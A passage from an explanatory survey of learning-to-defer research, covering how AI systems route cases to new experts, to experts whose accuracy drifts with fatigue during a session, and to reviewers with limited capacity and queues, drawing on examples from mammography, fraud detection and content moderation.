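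A system can hide the names and still use some knowledge about particular classes. If most doctors find a certain lesion hard, the prior for that class can reflect this, and it can also include a new doctor's assessment of her own skills. But the proofs cover only consistent renaming. A new doctor may differ from earlier ones in ways that no renaming would produce, such as being mediocre at everything.

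The method also needs far fewer answers from experts. Training L2D-Pop requires each expert's answers on the training images, which number 11,959 in the blood-cell data. Identity-Free Deferral uses only the 120 answers in each expert's context set. To make up for the missing answers, its training loss encourages deferral when the correct class is the one on which the expert seems strongest. The loss gives less weight to uncertain estimates, and without this weighting the system defers too much.

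Identifying the strongest class is itself difficult with so few cases. The paper proves that the choice will probably be right once the context set contains at least

n = ½ · ln(2K/δ) · (2/Δ)²

cases per class, where K is the number of classes, δ is the accepted risk of error and Δ is the gap between the expert's accuracy on their best class and on the next best. For eight classes, a 5% risk and a gap of 10 points, n is about 1,150. The blood-cell experiments had 15. The bound is cautious, but the problem is real at this scale. If an expert is right 95% of the time on one class and 85% of the time on the other seven, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the seven gets a perfect 15 out of 15. That class would then tie with the true best class or beat it.

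The results below show accuracy averaged over all deferral rates for experts whose accuracy varies widely from class to class. The L2D-Pop column gives the better of two variants.

| Images | New experts | L2D-Pop | Identity-Free Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Like the training experts | 78% | 80% |
| Skin lesions | Unlike them | 73% | 77% |
| Blood cells | Like the training experts | 78% | 81% |
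| Blood cells | Unlike them | 74% | 80% |
| Distorted photographs (ImageNet-16H) | Unlike the training experts | 63% | 66% |

Both methods do worse with unfamiliar experts, but L2D-Pop loses four or five points and Identity-Free Deferral only one to three. The methods perform about equally well when experts have more even skills. The photographs are the most valuable test because their labels come from real people, and Identity-Free Deferral leads by three points on them.

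On blood cells, the lead over L2D-Pop with unfamiliar experts is six points, down from 18 in the earlier version of the paper. Part of the drop is probably because the later experiments let a simulated expert's accuracy vary from image to image within a class, which ought to favour L2D-Pop. The six-point lead is therefore better evidence for describing experts class by class than the 18-point lead was.

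A system may not need a trained deferral rule at all. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction, in which the AI lists every label that remains plausible for a case instead of naming one. If the list is ambiguous, the system sends the case to the expert whose record on a small assessment set makes them most suitable. The paper reports that this can match or beat trained rules when data are scarce, with up to 91.3% fewer expert annotations. When a new person joins, the hospital would still have to assess them but would have nothing to retrain. The paper leaves removing the need for that assessment to future work.

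### Where the known answers come from

All of these methods need cases whose correct answers are known. Those answers are easy to get for benchmark images, but in breast screening they require a biopsy, or years of follow-up to confirm that a woman was healthy. About 97% of screening images are normal, so more than half of all random sets of 20 would contain no abnormal scans and couldn't show whether the new radiologist finds cancers.

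The hospital can deliberately include more cancers in the test set, but even with ten, the standard error on the detection rate of a radiologist who finds 85% of cancers would be 11 percentage points. She may also read a test set full of cancers differently from an ordinary list, and if she takes the test while fresh, her accuracy may drop later in the shift.

Content moderation may have no independent test, like a biopsy, to establish whether a post is abusive. The "correct" label is often what earlier moderators decided, so a context set measures how far a new moderator agrees with them. A new moderator who applies the policy better than their predecessors would look less accurate for disagreeing with them.

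### Skill that varies within a class

EA-L2D and Identity-Free Deferral both assume that an expert's accuracy on each class is an adequate description of their skill. But the system doesn't know the class of a new case, so it has to combine class-level accuracies with the AI's own probabilities. Suppose the AI gives a scan a 60% chance of being normal and a 40% chance of showing cancer. The radiologist is right on 95% of normal scans and 85% of cancers. The simplest estimate of her chance of being right on this scan is

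0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 85% = 91%

which is far above the AI's 60%, so the scan should go to her.

However, a scan that the AI is unsure about may well be harder than average for her too. Perhaps she is right on only 65% of normal scans that look this suspicious and 50% of cancers that look this faint. Her chance of being right on this scan is then 59%, and the AI should keep it. A class-level description doesn't show this, because it averages her difficult cases with the many easy ones. The error also falls mainly on the scans that might be deferred, since those the AI can classify confidently aren't candidates for deferral.

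Groups A and B in the running example could be women with less dense and more dense breast tissue. These groups would not be classes either, because each would include both healthy women and women with cancer. Madras and colleagues' hypothetical doctor, who is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment, also has a weakness within a single class. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* acknowledges that its class-level profiles miss such variation, but argues that in medical imaging, experts differ mainly in which classes they are good at.

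L2D-Pop with attention can in principle find finer differences because it compares the images themselves. Tailor and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, merging its 100 kinds of object into 20 broader classes. Each simulated expert was always right on 12 of the original kinds, spread over four of the broad classes. The system never received the finer labels, and its context set held just 100 images, about one per kind. The attention version still did better than the plain neural process, and much better than fine-tuning. But because each expert was perfect on its 12 kinds, a single context image could reveal a good deal. To show that a radiologist is somewhat better on one type of breast tissue than another, the context set would need many scans of each type, all with answers already confirmed.

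## When the same expert tires or warms up during a working session

A context set measures a radiologist's performance at one moment, so results from eight in the morning may not describe her at noon. A deferral rule could adjust for such changes if they are regular enough to predict. How much this would help depends on whether her accuracy changes enough to rise above or fall below the AI's.

### How much accuracy changes within a day

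*Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) compared 197 radiologists who read test sets of mammograms at different hours. Radiologists who read between 8 and 10 in the morning correctly cleared 82.7% of the normal cases, compared with 71.7% for those who read between 10 and noon. The figure was 81.4% in mid-afternoon and 74.0% in late afternoon. The share of cancers found did not differ significantly.

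Mou and colleagues cite the 11-point drop as evidence that experts drift, but the study that found it probably did not follow anyone through a day. The conference version, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (2020), reports 197 reading assessments, apparently one per radiologist, which would mean the early and late readers were different people. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading mammograms focus on early morning and mid afternoon*, the radiologists each read 60 cases at workshops during annual radiology conferences. The researchers ruled out fatigue as an explanation because a two-hour session is not comparable to a full working day. They suggested that late-morning readers were more cautious and called a scan suspicious whenever they had any doubt. An earlier comparison, *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection* (2011),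 assigned 69 radiologists to different hours and found no significant differences.

In real breast screening, readers seem to warm up. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 readers who examined the mammograms of more than a million women in England. As readers worked through 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they caught stayed level, while the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, so almost all the recalls they avoided were false alarms. Their time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55. A short break undid some of the improvement and a night's rest undid more. Easier cases at the end of the list can't explain this, because in half of the data two readers took each list in opposite orders and both showed the same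 pattern. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers became less willing to call a scan suspicious, rather than better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

That kind of shift can also lead radiologists to miss some cancers. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, studied 2.9 million readings in Norway and found that radiologists raised fewer false alarms later in a batch but also detected cancer at a lower rate. The study counted a cancer as missed only if a second radiologist had flagged it, so cancers that both overlooked do not appear in its figures.

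Errors of every kind may increase over a shift in other hospital work. In *Radiologists make more errors interpreting off hours body CT studies*, senior doctors rechecked abdominal and pelvic CT scans and counted an error only if it affected the patient's care. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* gives the error rates for 10,090 scans read by 32 radiologists in specialist training. The rate rose from 1.1% to 2.6% over the day shift and from 2.5% to 3.7% over the night shift.

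| Work | What the readers got right | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| English mammograms, first 30 cases of the day and cases 91–200 | Healthy women | 95.3% | 96.5% |
| Norwegian mammograms, 10th and 150th in a batch | Healthy women | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Norwegian mammograms, 10th and 150th in a batch | Cancers | 88.6% | 85.9% |
| CT scans, first and second part of the day shift | All scans | 98.9% | 97.4% |
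| CT scans, first and second part of the night shift | All scans | 97.5% | 96.3% |

These changes are between one and three points. A two-point fall makes the old rule wrong only where the expert led the AI by less than two points, so ignoring changes of this size would do little harm.

Averages over many readers can hide a few people who change a great deal. Mou and colleagues looked for such people in CIFAR-10H, where each of 2,571 crowdworkers labelled 200 images in one sitting. Only 18 workers (0.7%) were over 10 percentage points less accurate on the second hundred images than on the first, and nine of those 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. If every worker had a steady accuracy of 95%, chance alone would produce about one such drop, so most of the 18 probably did get worse.

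The quality of trainee radiologists' draft reports also seems to vary regularly over the day and week. Jan Vosshenrich and colleagues at the University Hospital Basel compared 117,402 of these drafts with the final versions approved by senior staff (RSNA, *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting*). The drafts resembled the final reports 16% less at the end of a shift than at the beginning. The resemblance recovered for a while after lunch and was lowest on Fridays. The 16% can't be converted into a number of errors, because a senior radiologist may rewrite a clumsy sentence as readily as a wrong diagnosis.

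### A rule that depends on time and recent answers

Mou and colleagues' method, Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer (EDA-L2D), leaves the classifier alone and lets the deferral rule change during a session:

defer x at step t when P_t(m = y | x) ≥ the largest P(y = k | x) over all labels k

Only the expert's side of the comparison depends on the time step t. Training sums the usual surrogate loss over all the steps, so each of the expert's answers must be recorded with its time in the session.

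The simpler of the two versions gives the network a separate "defer" score for each step, so a session of 50 images has 50 scores. In the image experiments, these scores share one classifier. This version can learn that an expert is usually weak around the fortieth image, but it can't detect that she is having a bad day, and it has no score for a fifty-first image.

The other version uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from each case to the next. At each step, it combines this memory with the current image and whether the expert's last known answer was right. During training, the network receives the expert's result at every step. After deployment, the expert answers only the deferred cases, so when the AI keeps a case, the network keeps using the last result it has. In this version, the expert's chance of being right depends on her recent record as well as on the case.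 Mou and colleagues prove that both versions lead to the optimal rule in principle, provided the recurrent network is flexible enough.

For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Mou and colleagues chose three of the 18 crowdworkers who had got worse and gave simulated experts the same accuracy curves. Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Worker 1004's accuracy fell to about 15% for about 20 images and then recovered. Worker 54 improved at first, stayed almost perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. They also replayed the workers' real answers in their original order. The table shows the accuracy of the AI and expert together.

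| Test and deferral rule | Worker 454 | Worker 1004 | Worker 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers, rule ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Simulated answers, per-step rule | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Simulated answers, recurrent rule | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Simulated answers, recurrent rule without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| Real answers, rule ignores time | 87.7% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
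| Real answers, recurrent rule | 91.5% | 90.8% | 96.1% |

The recurrent rule's gains on real answers are about as large as on simulated ones, though for worker 54 the gain is too small to distinguish from chance with only 200 answers. This evidence is useful because real workers, unlike the simulated experts, find some images harder than others. But the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers that the researchers replayed, so the test doesn't show whether a pattern learned from one session would hold in a later one, as a hospital would need it to.

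Feedback on the expert's answers made little difference. Withholding all of it reduced worker 454's total gain of 3.3 points by at most 0.36, and reduced the other two workers' gains by less than 0.05. When an expert follows a familiar pattern, the network can predict her accuracy from her position in the session alone. This is useful in breast screening, where biopsy results arrive long after the session ends.

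Feedback matters more when the expert departs from the pattern. Mou and colleagues lowered the simulated expert's accuracy by an extra 15 points for five images at a time. During these dips, the benefit of feedback was 0.58 points for worker 454 and 0.39 for worker 1004. Feedback only partly made up for the dips. For worker 1004, the recurrent rule's lead over the rule that ignored time still shrank from 2.15 to 0.74 points. In tests without dips, delaying feedback reduced its benefit more than making some of it wrong. For worker 454, the benefit fell from 0.36 to 0.15 points when results arrived only every ten images, and to 0.27 when 30% of the results were reversed.

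The recurrent rule can also do harm in sessions longer than those it was trained on. When worker 54's session ran ten images longer and accuracy dropped by 10 points, the recurrent rule did 1.6 points worse than the rule that ignored time. The per-step rule, which reused its last score, stayed ahead in every such test. On this evidence, most of the benefit comes from the timetable, and a hospital with regular shifts might do just as well with the simpler per-step rule.

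For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues rescaled the working-week pattern from the Basel reports to run from 69.5% to 88.5%, the range of accuracies that individual radiologists had achieved on five kinds of finding in the CheXpert data. These changes were too small to affect which reader should get a case, so the researchers amplified them until accuracy swung between about 50% and 100%. They measured the system by AUROC, the chance that it scores a patient with a finding higher than a patient without it. With a separate model for each weekday, both versions of EDA-L2D raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84 on the general pattern, and from 0.77 to 0.81 on a pattern from the emergency department.

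Mou and colleagues describe the amplified curves as a stress test, and the results show that the method can follow an expert who changes a lot. The range before amplification is more informative for a hospital. Even that range probably exaggerates the changes within a week, because its lowest and highest values come from two different findings, not from different hours.

The third task was to label tweets as hate speech, merely offensive, or neither. The simulated experts worked in sessions of ten tweets. One declined steadily from 100% to 55% accuracy, another warmed up and then tired, and a third improved with practice from 65% to about 94%. The classifier alone was right about 88% of the time. The recurrent rule beat the rule that ignored time by 1.35, 1.33 and 0.88 points respectively. The last result shows the method also works for an expert who starts out weaker than the AI and overtakes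 it.

### A rule that depends on the number of deferred cases

Zhang and colleagues call their method FALCON. If n is the number of cases deferred to the expert so far in the session, her accuracy w is

w(n) = start + (peak − start) · (n / n₁)², up to n₁ cases

w(n) = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k · (n − n₂))), after that

The first line describes the warm-up, which ends after n₁ cases. The second describes fatigue. Half of the decline is complete at n₂ cases, and k sets how abrupt the decline is. For a session of 100 cases, one of the paper's example curves starts at 90% and reaches 100% after five deferred cases. It falls to about 85% after 38 cases and 73% after 60, and it never drops below 70%.

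A neural network with a memory of earlier steps takes the current image and n and outputs a probability of deferring. The network doesn't receive the expert's results, so it can't tell someone who tires quickly from someone who tires slowly. To prepare it for both, Zhang and colleagues draw a new accuracy curve at random for each training session. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the starting accuracy is between 70% and 90%, the peak between 80% and 100%, and the floor between 40% and 50%.

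The network learns by trial and error in simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images. It receives a reward of one for every correct decision, whichever reader made it. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard training method, then makes choices more likely if they led to more reward over the rest of the session than expected, and limits how far each update can change the policy.

Two penalties enforce the workload limits during training. One grows while the system defers too many cases, and the other grows while it defers too few. For example, to have the system decide about 40% of cases itself, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65% of cases deferred. The limits apply to the average session, so an individual session can fall outside them, and the method does not account for cases waiting in a queue.

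Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on FA-L2D, a benchmark they built by combining their fatigue curves with four image collections. FALCON's accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, was higher than the best earlier method's by 3.0 points on CIFAR-100, 0.9 on slides of colon tissue, 1.1 on photographs sorted by emotion and 1.5 on microscope images of mouse bone. The next table shows how its lead on CIFAR-100 varied with the amount of fatigue when they trained every method on the fatigue curve being tested.

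| Simulated expert | Best earlier method | FALCON | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 78.8% | 79.6% | 0.8 points |
| Peaks around case 40, then slowly declines | 73.1% | 76.9% | 3.8 points |
| Falls from over 90% to under 50% within 80 cases | 67.4% | 72.4% | 5.0 points |

The lead grows with fatigue, as it should if FALCON's advantage comes from managing the expert's workload. Without training on the specific curve, FALCON lost less than a point each time. The comparison may still overstate its advantage somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues trained the earlier methods on complete sequences of expert answers, which probably represent someone who judges every case. In the test, the AI kept some of the cases, so the expert would have been less tired than the one in the training data.

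They also tested whether memory alone would be enough by giving Mozannar and Sontag's method the same kind of memory as FALCON, but not its training by reward. This version improved when the system deferred few cases and got worse when it deferred many. Planning ahead seems to matter most when the expert has a heavy load.

In another test on the colon slides, Zhang and colleagues used a curve from Helen Cowley and Alastair Gale's 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best. They present this as validation against real human behaviour, but only the shape of the curve came from people. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no loss of sensitivity over 200 readings in a far larger study of real screening. If English mammogram readers are typical, a rule trained on the 1997 curve would take mammograms away from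 radiologists as they were raising fewer false alarms.

### Time or workload

EDA-L2D treats fatigue as drift, because t advances with every case, while FALCON treats it as reaction, because only deferrals add to n. For the tweets, Mou and colleagues kept the shape of FALCON's fatigue curve but replaced the number of deferred cases with the time step. This difference can change whether the AI should defer. Suppose a radiologist's accuracy follows the example curve above, the AI has kept half of the scans so far, and the next scan is the sixtieth. Her accuracy is about 73% if she tires with every scan that arrives, but about 90% if she tires only from the 30 she has read. An AI that is right on 80% of scans like this one should keep it in the first case and defer it in the second.

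Whether elapsed time or workload better predicts an expert's fatigue depends partly on what she does while the AI decides cases. Time may be a good guide if she fills the gaps with other demanding work, but workload is probably better if she rests. The crowdworkers behind EDA-L2D's curves labelled all 200 images themselves, so their records can't separate the effects of time and workload. If labelling tired them, they would have stayed accurate for longer had an AI taken half the images, and a schedule based on their original curves would take cases away from them too soon.

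Hospital data also tend to mix the effects of time and workload. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, emergency reports needed no more correction at night than by day. But the radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and the hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift.

The AI can even cause a decline that would not otherwise occur. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* compared 1,700 examinations with and without an AI that alerts the doctor to possible growths in the bowel. Without the AI, doctors found growths in about 40% of patients throughout the day. With it, they found growths in 49.9% of patients in their first three procedures and 39.9% in later ones. The authors suspect that doctors tire of the alerts. These systems assist the doctor rather than defer cases, and other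 studies have found a decline without any AI, including one cited in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* in which detection fell from 26.1% in the morning to 21.0% in the afternoon. Still, the first study suggests that a fatigue curve recorded before an AI is introduced may not apply afterwards.

### What the simulated experts leave out

Neither method has been tested with a live expert. Apart from the replayed crowdworker answers, both sets of experiments used simulated experts who, at any given moment, were equally accurate on every case. Real fatigue may reduce accuracy more on difficult cases than on easy ones. Deferred cases tend to be difficult, so an expert's accuracy on them could fall faster than her average accuracy.

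If a radiologist's threshold for flagging a mammogram shifts, she becomes more accurate on one class of scan, normal or cancerous, and may become less accurate on the other. Suppose she clears 11% fewer of the normal scans in the late morning, as in the workshop comparison, but finds cancers as well as before. Her chance of being right falls by 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 points on a scan with a 60% chance of being normal, but by only 2.2 points on one with a 20% chance. A system that tracked only her overall accuracy would take back too many of the suspicious scans, on which she is almost as good as before.

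FALCON also treats every deferred case as equally tiring. An obvious fracture adds as much to n as an ambiguous shadow that takes ten minutes to judge. It also assumes that the expert doesn't recover before the session ends, although the Basel reports improved after lunch. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left recovery out to isolate the effect of each deferral on later accuracy. EDA-L2D can learn a recovery that always comes at the same point in the session. If lunch is an hour late, EDA-L2D has to rely on feedback, and a system that has almost stopped deferring gets very little of it. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case just to check on the expert, an idea from systems that learn while they run.

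### Using accuracy records to monitor staff

A system that tracks an expert's accuracy through the day needs a record of when she was right or wrong. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and argue that the records should be used only for deferral decisions. Otherwise, a manager might see that a radiologist makes more mistakes after three o'clock and use this when deciding about her contract.

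The records would also be a poor basis for judging her. They cover only the cases the AI deferred, which tend to be hard, so she could look worse than a colleague who also reads easy ones. Her figures would change whenever the hospital adjusted the rule, even if her skill stayed the same.

The two methods need different amounts of personal data. In use, FALCON needs only a count of the cases each expert has judged, although someone would have to measure real accuracy to choose a realistic fatigue curve. The per-step version of EDA-L2D needs time-stamped answers for training but none afterwards. The recurrent version is designed to receive the expert's results continuously, but withholding them reduced performance so little when the expert followed a familiar pattern that a hospital could reasonably choose not to collect them during sessions. The system would then be slower to detect an unusually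 bad day.

Mou and colleagues also warn that when the system estimates that an expert has become unreliable, it decides more cases itself, so people see fewer of its mistakes. They therefore recommend that experts always be able to override the system.

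## When there are too few reviewers for the cases deferred

A reviewer can judge only so many cases in an hour, but the optimal deferral rule ignores this limit because it considers each case alone. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) give the example of online shopping, where thousands of purchases arrive every day and fraud analysts have time to check perhaps 5% of them. If one analyst is better than the AI and every colleague on all purchases, learning to defer sends that analyst everything. Leitão and colleagues argue that the best analyst should instead get the hardest purchases, on which the others are most likely to go wrong.

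Suppose 100 suspicious purchases arrive in a day, 50 easy and 50 hard, and two analysts can check 50 each. The first analyst is right on 95% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. The second is right on 93% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones.

| First analyst checks | Second analyst checks | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (impossible) | Nothing | 92.5% |
| A random half | The other half | 87% |
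| The easy purchases | The hard purchases | 82.5% |
| The hard purchases | The easy purchases | 91.5% |

If the purchases arrive in random order, a system that follows the case-by-case rule until the first analyst runs out of time, then sends the rest to the second, gets about 87% right. Saving the first analyst for the hard purchases gets 91.5%, because the first analyst is 20 points more accurate than the second on hard purchases but only 2 points more accurate on easy ones. To assign purchases this way, the system has to compare them with one another as well as compare the analysts on each one.

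### How a small slowdown doubles the wait

If nothing limits the number of deferrals, the cases form a queue. Suppose the AI defers 9 cases an hour to one reviewer, who can clear 10. She seems to have time to spare, but cases sometimes arrive in clusters, and she can't use an idle quarter of an hour to work on cases that haven't arrived yet. The average time from deferral to decision, in hours, is

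1 / (cases she can clear per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

which is 1 / (10 − 9), or one hour, although she spends only six minutes on the average case. If she slows by 5%, to 9.5 cases an hour, the average time becomes 1 / (9.5 − 9), or two hours. If she slows by 10%, the queue grows for as long as the cases keep coming.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of one another, that review times follow an exponential distribution, and that a single reviewer takes the cases in order. It gives the average wait once the queue has settled. If every case took her the same time, the average wait would still almost double, from 33 minutes before the slowdown to 63 minutes after it.

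Each deferral also delays the cases behind it. When the reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour, one more deferral adds about 10 hours of waiting in total, one hour for the case itself and nine for the others. After the 5% slowdown, it adds 38 hours. Her accuracy hasn't changed, so a system that compares only accuracies would keep deferring 9 cases an hour. It would have to defer 8.5 an hour to bring the average wait back to one hour.

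### Fixed limits on each reviewer's workload

One way to prevent a queue is to limit how many cases each reviewer gets. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, apply such limits across a batch of cases, such as a day's fraud alerts. In their method, DeCCaF, one model estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent, and another estimates the chance that a given analyst would judge it correctly. The second model takes the analyst's identity as an input, so training it requires only one analyst's judgment for each past case. A solver then searches for the assignment that gives the most expected correct decisions while keeping everyone within their limit. Finding the best assignment can take extremely long, but Alves and colleagues saw no significant improvement after 60 seconds.

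Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones, using nine simulated analysts who each had about 2,900 past decisions on record and whose errors depended on the details of the application. In the main cost setting, wrongly rejecting an honest applicant cost about 6% as much as accepting a fraudulent one. With each accepted fraud counted as 1, DeCCaF's errors cost 3.40 per 100 alerts at the lower of two alert rates, compared with 4.58 for the AI alone, 4.0 for random assignment and 3.63 for a one-vs-all system that gave each alert to the highest-scoring analyst with time left. DeCCaF was significantly better than the one-vs-all system in five of six scenarios, and they report an average cost reduction of 8.4%.

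Planning the whole batch may account for only part of that gain, because the one-vs-all system also trained a separate model on each analyst's decisions, while DeCCaF learned from the whole team's. In the remaining scenario, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment, and its estimates ranked the analysts' chances of being right worse than guessing would. The tests also gave the AI about a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst, so they show how well DeCCaF distributes work but not how much the AI should keep. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) offers a dataset for wider comparisons, with 50 simulated fraud analysts, limits on their capacity and 300 test scenarios.

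Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, build the limits into training instead. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the system estimates the answers that experts did not give and assigns cases according to how well each reader suits them. It then shifts these assignments as little as possible until every reader's average share lies within chosen bounds. In the second, it trains its networks on the completed records and the adjusted assignments. The adjustment in effect penalises the use of each overused reader, by an amount the system calculates. Setting such a penalty by hand proved unreliable. When Nguyen and colleagues wanted the AI to decide 20% of cases on CIFAR-100, one penalty led it to decide none and a larger one led it to decide all of them.

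Dividing the work evenly reduced accuracy only slightly in their tests. On tissue slides, three experts were right 91%, 87% and 99% of the time, and the AI was right 82% of the time. Without workload limits, the system sent 46% of the slides to the best expert and got 97.4% right overall. When it divided the slides meant for humans about equally among the experts, the best expert received 26% of all slides and the system got 96.4% right.

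That one-point advantage for the uneven split depends on the best expert staying 99% accurate while judging nearly half of the slides. If the heavier load lowered this expert's accuracy by more than about 2.3 points, the even split would be better. Real readers' accuracy changed by one to three points over a session in the studies of mammograms and CT scans, so the two splits might be about equally good. Nguyen and colleagues warn against overworking the best expert, and cite a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50.

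On microscope images of mouse bone, splitting the cases equally was more accurate even without fatigue. The eight experts performed differently on the training and test images, and the system without limits had relied on whoever did best in training. Spreading the work therefore gives some protection against changes in experts' performance as well as overload.

### Rules that depend on the queue

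Fixed limits on deferrals can leave reviewers idle when few cases arrive and still create a backlog when many arrive at once. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a deferral rule for such platforms that depends on how many posts are already waiting for review.

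In the model, the AI keeps or removes each post at once, and a reviewer can reverse the decision later. Let r be the expected harm per minute from relying on the AI's decision, whether it has kept a harmful post or removed a harmless one, and let ℓ be the number of minutes the post matters. If no one reviews the post, the expected harm is r · ℓ. A review after d minutes reduces this to r · d.

Suppose one post arrives every minute and the only reviewer takes two minutes per post on average. Ideally, she would review half of the posts promptly, which would halve the loss from using the AI alone. If the AI defers every post, the queue grows until most posts no longer matter by the time she reaches them, and the loss is at least two-thirds of the AI-only loss. A fixed threshold on how harmful a post seems can also fail, because a change in the posts can make it send her too many or none.

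Lykouris and Weng's rule, BACID, admits a post to the queue when

β · r · ℓ ≥ the number of posts of the same type already waiting

where β sets how long a queue the platform will tolerate. In their simulation, one type of post was mostly harmless and the other was close to the borderline. With posts that matter for 500 periods and the paper's standard choice of β, the rule admits a borderline post if no more than five others are waiting, but a mostly harmless one only if no more than one is. When a reviewer becomes free, she takes the oldest post from the type with the longest queue, after an adjustment for how quickly she can review each type.

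The simulation alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000. BACID had no information about these changes, but its loss stayed close to that of an ideal schedule in which admitted posts never wait. A competing rule that used the arrival rates and the number of reviewers on duty, but not the length of the queue, did much worse. It could match average admissions to the available staff but couldn't admit fewer posts when an unlucky run had already filled the queue.

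BACID relies on an estimate of how harmful each type of post tends to be. If the AI has to learn this from the reviews, always serving the longest queue can keep it from learning about some types. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, text posts always form the longer queue, so reviewers never see a video and the AI leaves every video up, although 95% are harmful. Their remedy sends posts from types whose harmfulness is still uncertain to the front of the queue, one at a time.

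Saketos and colleagues combine learning with the optimal rule for a queue, which compares the expected cost of an AI error with the marginal cost of deferral. In their system, a language model answers questions and can defer to experts who are always right. It generates 20 answers to each question and chooses the most common one. The share of the 20 that match it serves as the model's confidence, but the system must learn how often the model is right at each confidence level.

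The state of the system is the confidence level of the current question and the number of questions waiting. That number changes by

waiting next = max(0, waiting now + new deferral − reviews completed)

Each question waiting for review adds a small penalty per round, and the system can't defer at all when the queue is full. Deferring another question adds a larger penalty when the queue is longer, so the system may defer a doubtful answer when no questions are waiting but accept an equally doubtful one when five are waiting.

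The system learns whether an answer was right only if it deferred the question, and only once an expert has dealt with it. A long queue therefore slows learning as well as decisions. The proposed algorithm, KL-PBD, repeats these steps:

1. It adds any reviews that have just arrived to the record for their confidence level.
2. For each level, it calculates the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the record. This starts at zero.
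3. It treats these low estimates as the truth and works backwards from the end of the run to find the marginal cost of deferral at the current queue length.
4. It defers if the expected cost of an AI error, based on the low estimate, is higher than the marginal cost.

In a run of 100,000 questions, if the model has been right 20 times out of 20 at some level, the system treats it as only 50% accurate at that level. After 100 out of 100, the figure is 87%. This caution is useful because an estimate that is too low leads the system to defer and get a review that can correct the estimate, whereas one that is too high leads it to keep the answers, so the error may never be discovered.

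Saketos and colleagues prove an upper limit on the algorithm's regret, which is its extra loss compared with the best policy for someone who faces the same queue but knows the model's true accuracy at every confidence level. With K confidence levels and T rounds, regret grows at most in proportion to K · log T if the accuracies are well away from the points where the best decision changes. In the worst case, it grows roughly with √(K · T). They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

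The experiments used questions from school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exams, and the answer key served as the expert. The expert had a 35% chance of completing a review in each round, and a wrong answer carried a penalty of 1. The table shows the average regret after 100,000 medical questions for one of the language models, Qwen3-4B.

| Deferral rule | Regret |
|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 |
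| KL-PBD with less cautious estimates | 40 |
| Same rule with average accuracy so far | 2,237 |
| Same rule, taking the model's confidence at face value | 2,579 |
| Learns cautiously but ignores the queue until it is full | 7,611 |

Ignoring the queue did the most harm here. When the expert was slower, with a 20% chance of completing a review, the queue was full in 41% to 56% of rounds under the rules that ignored it. Ignoring the queue did no harm when the expert finished every review before the next question, and it mattered little on school mathematics, where this model was right 95% of the time and rarely needed to defer.

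In a synthetic test, the system's accuracy depended heavily on how fast the expert worked. The system got 99.4% of questions right with an expert who answered at once, but 77.1% with one who had a 20% chance of finishing in each round. The AI alone got 67.8%. The slower expert was just as accurate as the faster one, but the system could consult the slower expert far less often.

### When staffing changes after deployment

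None of these methods lets a reviewer's accuracy fall as the workload rises. They also respond differently when reviewers leave.

| Method | Assumed reviewer accuracy | Staffing information used | If several reviewers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alves and colleagues | Depends on the analyst and the case | Limits entered for each batch | Divides the work among those who remain |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Depends on the expert and the case | Shares set during training | Keeps deferring to people who have left until someone retrains or overrides it |
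| Lykouris and Weng | Always right | Current queue | Admits fewer posts once the queue grows |
| Saketos and colleagues | Always right | Current queue and usual speed of review | Defers less as the queue grows, but underestimates how long it will take to clear |

DeCCaF can set an absent analyst's limit to zero without retraining, but it has no record for estimating a new analyst's skill. BACID and KL-PBD can adjust to a shorter or longer queue, but they cannot detect that a newcomer is less accurate than their predecessor.

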